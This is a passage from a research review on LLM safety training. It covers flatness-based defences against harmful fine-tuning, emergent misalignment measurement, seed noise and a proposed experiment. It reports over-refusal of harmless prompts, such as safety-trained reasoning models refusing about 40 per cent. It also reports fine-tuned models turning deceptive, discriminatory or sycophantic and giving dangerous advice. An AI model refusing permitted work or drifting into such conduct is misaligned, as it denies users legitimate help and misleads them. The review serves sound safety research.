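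The protection also depends on the settings of the later fine-tuning. With Antibody, the rate of harmful answers stayed below 10 per cent for up to 100 epochs, but it began to rise substantially at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Nguyen, Le and colleagues tested only the complete method in this sweep, so we don't know how long the flatness term would protect the model on its own.

### ShaPO

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, apply SAM to preference training, but only in the parts of the model most relevant to safety. Their method, ShaPO, solves

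min over θ of [ max over ‖ε_S‖ ≤ ρ of L_align(θ + ε_S) ]

where ε_S may change only a chosen subset S of the weights. To find S, they train a linear classifier to separate safe from unsafe answers by their final-layer activations, then select the 1 per cent of neurons whose output is most closely aligned with the classifier's direction. At regular intervals during training, ShaPO moves the weights in S uphill by ρ, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the whole model.

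The paper's reason for flattening selectively is that changing fewer than 0.5 per cent of the neurons produced over 80 per cent of the worst-case rise in the safety loss. Flattening everything could also restrict weights the model needs for other purposes.

They trained Llama-3-8B on one safety dataset and tested it on four others. The table averages the ASR from two automatic judges across the four tests. Dr.DPO is a version of DPO that handles unreliable preference labels better. The second row averages the two figures reported for adding selective flatness to plain DPO.

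| Training method | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 22.85 |
| DPO with selective flatness | 20.2 |
| Dr.DPO | 2.09 |
| ShaPO, token-level | 1.37 |
| ShaPO, reward-level | 0.70 |

Most of the gap between DPO and ShaPO comes from a better objective. Replacing DPO with Dr.DPO lowers the attack success rate by about 21 points, while adding selective flatness to DPO lowers it by less than 3. Reward-level ShaPO also learns from a separate reward model, which explains part of its advantage. Flatness may still help when the objective is already good, since token-level ShaPO has about a third fewer failures than Dr.DPO. However, both failure rates are very low.

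Limiting flatness to selected weights also matters less than the motivation for it suggests. According to one judge, the attack success rate on the new tests is 28.78 per cent with plain DPO, 26.83 with flatness applied to all the weights and 26.31 with the selective version. On the dataset used for training, the selective version is slightly worse than plain DPO according to the same judge (27.32 against 26.57).

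Yang, Tao and colleagues also report that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian falls as safety improves, from 14.95 with DPO to 9.50 with Dr.DPO and 6.25 with ShaPO. But Dr.DPO doesn't optimize for flatness, so lower sharpness may be a result of successful training. For a preference loss of −log σ(m), where m measures how strongly the model prefers the safe answer, the curvature with respect to m is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is 0.20 at m = 1 and 0.018 at m = 4. A model with stronger preferences will therefore tend to look flatter however it was trained.

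Antibody's tests measure whether refusals survive harmful fine-tuning, while ShaPO's measure whether they extend to new prompts and survive errors in the training labels. Neither paper's main experiments measure how many tokens deep the refusals go, so training for flatness may help without making safety deeper in Qi, Panda and colleagues' sense.

### Small changes to hidden activations

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested refusals by disturbing a model's hidden activations instead of its weights. Under these disturbances, several chat models that almost never gave unsafe answers in normal conditions failed nearly as often as their base models. The researchers think safety training changed what these models say without changing their internal representations enough.

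A proposed method called layer-wise adversarial patch training fine-tunes a model while disturbing the layers where its refusals are most fragile. This made refusals more robust to similar disturbances in held-out tests, with little effect on general abilities. Like SAM, it trains the model to behave well after a disturbance. But the disturbances were about as large as the normal variation in the activations, so by that measure they were not small. Robustness to them also doesn't guarantee that refusals will survive benign fine-tuning, which changes many layers at once.

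### Pretraining order and over-refusal

Stronger safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both responded safely to every directly stated harmful request, but were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered pieces. They also refused 41.2 and 36.4 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6 per cent for the original model.

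How far refusals spread may depend partly on what a model learned before safety training. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained tiny two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks, copying either the first or the last symbol of a string. The network had to work out from four examples which task applied. Some networks saw equal shares of the two tasks throughout, while others began with a 90 to 10 mixture that gradually moved to equal shares. All 100 networks that began with the uneven mixture learned both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 trained on equal shares throughout did.

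The researchers then trained the successful networks to refuse one task, with the other task making up 10 per cent of the examples. Networks from the balanced curriculum also refused many sequences from the task they were supposed to keep, especially early in refusal training, while those from the imbalanced curriculum rarely did. This over-refusal partly faded with further training, so stopping too early could leave more of it.

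The cause seems to be whether the two tasks use the same parts of the network. When the researchers disabled the second attention block, accuracy in the balanced networks fell to about half on both tasks. In the imbalanced networks, it fell to 2 per cent on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99 per cent on copying the last. Refusal training then built on the parts that already handled each task, so it could affect one task without the other only if different parts handled them.

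Bruijns and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds per setting, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay, network width and starting mixture one at a time. The advantage of the imbalanced curriculum broadly held. Some settings also produced separate parts under the balanced curriculum, and those networks over-refused less. Optimization settings can therefore have a similar effect to the order of the data, but less reliably.

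Across all these runs, the correlation between separation and peak over-refusal was −0.70 in two-layer networks and −0.21 in four-layer networks. Separation therefore accounts for about half of the variation in peak over-refusal in the smaller networks and 4 per cent in the larger ones. Both correlations pool runs from the two curricula, so they may partly reflect other differences between the curricula. These results are weak evidence that the same mechanism would operate in a language model with dozens of layers.

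A second experiment used an artificial language with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". Some networks were trained on few rule violations at first and many later, while others had the same total spread evenly through training. After fine-tuning on correct sentences only, both groups rarely broke the rules when generating text freely, but the networks with few early violations did better on prompts designed to test a specific rule. This held across a tenfold range of learning rates, batch sizes from 10 to 200 and depths from one to eight layers.

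Reversing the order, so that most violations came early, led to fewer violations at the end of pretraining but more after fine-tuning, about as bad a result as keeping the share of violations high throughout. If large models behave the same way, the settings of safety training can only partly make up for what a model learned first, and the model's behaviour just before safety training will not predict how well that training works.

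## Whether the reported differences exceed the noise

Many claims about fine-tuning settings rest on one or two runs per setting and a few dozen test prompts. A difference between two settings means little until we know how much runs with the same settings differ. Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment with both seeds in only two of 12 open models. Zhang and colleagues found that the largest advantage of one schedule over another shrank from 14 points to 1.5 as they added questions.

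### Runs that differ only in the random seed

The June 2025 study *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured this noise for benign fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They ran each combination with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. Including runs on self-generated answers, this gave 150 checkpoints. They scored each checkpoint by the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests that it fulfilled.

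In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap comes from the test, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of each token partly random. Testing the same model five times also gave different scores, and the spread was generally larger for fine-tuned models than for the originals. But models trained with different seeds still scored differently at a temperature of zero, which removes that randomness.

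Fine-tuning made both models substantially more harmful in every case, so that basic finding holds despite the noise. Smaller differences are less certain. For example, Llama's average score was higher at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with one run could have concluded the opposite.

Kim and colleagues' tuned settings lowered the attack success rate by 50 points for Qwen2.5 and 31 for Phi-3, far more than a change of seed is likely to produce. The 11-point drop for Llama-2 is less certain. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests and the nine-point gap was the largest that Fraser and colleagues saw.

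They recommend running each experiment several times, even if that means testing fewer models, and changing one variable at a time. For instance, if two datasets differ in size, training on both with the same batch size and number of epochs also changes the number of steps. They also want researchers to test every generation setting that users can choose, and to grade how harmful an answer is instead of only counting refusals. Asked for insults to use at a family dinner, Llama made a harmless remark about the economy and Mistral produced a list of abuse, but the automatic judge counted both as fulfilling the request.

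A confidence interval from a single run usually accounts only for the choice of test items, so it can miss variation between training runs. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), training on 2,348 examples instead of 2,000 changed a model's score by 0.010, with an interval that excluded zero. The effect disappeared when the team retrained the model with three new seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

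### What the usual misalignment score counts

Most studies of emergent misalignment use the original eight questions or a slightly longer list. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared scores on these questions with results from a much broader test. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with the same settings and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on 3,202 items.

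The eight-question score tracked the average change across behaviours well (a rank correlation of 0.84), but it often failed to show which behaviours had changed. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18 on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible increase. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical eight-question scores, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on this scale in at least one behaviour. Two learning rates could therefore look equally safe on the eight questions even if one had made the model much more deceptive. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so some of these differences may be due to the random seed.

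The usual score can also count answers about the training topic as broad misalignment. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, argue that it mixes three things:

- bad answers to questions on the training topic
- answers that bring the training topic or style into unrelated questions
- a general shift towards a misaligned persona

Hao and Andrews think only the general shift should count as emergent. To see how much this matters, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, such as customer support, finance questions and fiction, and asked each model the 48 pre-registered questions 15 times. A judge using the standard prompt rated answers from several of these models as misaligned. But the fiction model had answered a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling, story-like reply, and models trained to write SQL or JSON had answered ordinary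 questions in those formats. The customer-support model told a user it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, an error Hao and Andrews attribute to ignorance.

Hao and Andrews then described the training data to the judge and told it to count only the general shift. The rates fell, leaving what they call trace amounts of emergent misalignment in the finance and fiction models. The new prompt may exclude too much, since one answer can both drift towards the training topic and show a real change in values. They accept that these categories overlap, and they checked the new judge only by reading samples.

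In a reply to the post, Jan Betley distinguished between showing that emergent misalignment exists and measuring how strong it is. A few clear examples are enough to show that it exists. When comparing models, however, researchers must check that one doesn't score worse merely because it brings up its training topic more often. This applies to all studies of training settings, because they compare models. A longer run or a higher learning rate could plausibly make a model return to its training topic more often, which would count as broader misalignment under the usual score.

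Low rates of misaligned answers are especially hard to interpret. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on unpopular tastes in art and music, with no harmful content. On the original eight questions, 5.9 per cent of the model's coherent answers counted as misaligned. They note that another team had reported only 4.0 per cent after training on misaligned code. A rate of about 5 per cent may therefore reflect unusual training data of any kind, so a matched control is important.

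Rescoring the same answers could also change the measured misalignment rate. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 26.9 per cent if only scores below 30 counted as misaligned and 42.0 per cent if a score of exactly 30 also did. Averaging over the probabilities the judge assigned to each possible score produced a rate of 32.7 per cent under either rule. For the model trained on unpopular tastes, switching the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.7 to 8.0 per cent.

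Comparisons within one study depend less on the choice of threshold or judge than absolute rates do. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), moving the cut-off anywhere between 20 and 40 left the direction of the effect unchanged in more than 96 per cent of runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise found that its rates changed with the threshold but its before-and-after trends did not. Very small effects are less reliable. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) used three judges that mostly agreed, but in one comparison one judge's scores showed a difference of 0.6 points and the other two judges' scores showed none.

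### How many answers and runs a comparison needs

Suppose one setting produces misaligned answers 5 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the number of independent answers needed from each run is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.02, this is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0196) / 0.0009, or about 585.

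Repeated answers to one question are not independent, because some questions bring out misalignment much more than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that ignoring such groups can make a standard error look three times smaller than it is. If a model answers each question K times, and two answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth only

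n / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Gupta and colleagues asked 8 questions 150 times each, Hao and Andrews asked 48 questions 15 times each, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions with 8 answers each. The correlations in this table are only illustrative:

| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
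| 8 | 150 | 1,200 | 75 | 26 |
| 48 | 15 | 720 | 300 | 138 |
| 168 | 8 | 1,344 | 791 | 434 |
| 585 | 1 | 585 | 585 | 585 |

Asking the same eight questions more times adds little precision. If answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, even an unlimited number of answers to all eight would give only as much information as 80 independent answers.

The correction can change how strong a published difference looks. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, a model trained on financial advice gave misaligned answers 34.5 per cent of the time, compared with 26.8 per cent for one trained on medical advice. The gap is 4.4 standard errors if the answers are independent but 2.5 if ρ is 0.3.

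The table overstates the noise when both models answer the same questions, because researchers can then compare the models question by question. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

Sampling more answers from each model doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If the true misalignment rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 3-point difference between settings takes about 7.85 × 2 × 2² / 3², or seven runs per setting, even with unlimited answers. Allowing for uncertainty in the standard deviation raises this to eight. With a standard deviation of 4 points, it would take about 28 runs per setting. A 30-point difference would be clear after a few runs.

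### An experiment to separate the four views

No published study has enough seeds, datasets and measurements to separate the four views, but such an experiment looks feasible. The design here is new. It uses a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, because *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment rates of up to 36 per cent after one epoch of full fine-tuning on a model of that size. There would be five datasets:

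- Dolly, to test whether refusals survive benign fine-tuning
- bad medical advice, and good answers of similar length to the same questions
- risky financial advice, and safe answers of similar length to the same questions

Researchers would train on each dataset with three learning rates and two batch sizes, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The learning rates would be three times apart within each method. With eight seeds for each combination, this makes 480 runs. Each run would go as follows:

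1. Hold the learning rate constant after warm-up, and save a checkpoint whenever the training loss reaches one of six values chosen in advance.
2. From each checkpoint, train a copy for a few more steps while lowering the learning rate to zero, to remove noise from the weights. Measure the copy's loss again, and use that figure to match runs.
3. Ask each copy 600 harmless questions unrelated to the training topic, 300 harmful ones and 300 harmless ones that look harmful, once each. Also test its general knowledge and its skill at the trained task.
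4. Record how far the weights have moved and how sharp the loss on refusals is, using the model's own refusals.

That comes to about 3.5 million answers, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated more than one million. A smaller version with only Dolly and bad medical advice would need 192 runs. A few extra runs with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) would test whether seeking flat regions helps at equal loss.

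These results would count against each view:

| View | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Badly chosen settings do most of the damage | After training on Dolly, models with equal loss refuse equally often at every learning rate and batch size, or refusals depend much more on the dataset than on the settings |
| Training too long does most of the damage | Broad misalignment grows in step with skill at the trained task from the start, so no checkpoint has most of the skill and little of the harm |
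| Only the training loss matters | At equal loss on the same data, models trained with different settings differ by more than the variation between seeds can explain |
| The shape of the loss surface matters | Among runs with equal loss and equal movement of the weights, sharpness at one checkpoint doesn't predict refusals at the next, and SAM gives no advantage |

If models did differ at equal loss, comparing them by learning rate would show whether large steps or extra steps do more harm. It could also be that the first view is right about lost refusals and the third about the spread of bad behaviour.

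Two curves that appear to overlap are weak evidence of no effect unless the researchers decided beforehand how small a difference they would ignore. With eight seeds per combination and a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a difference would extend about 2 points either way. The experiment could usually rule out an effect of 5 points, but not one of 1 point.
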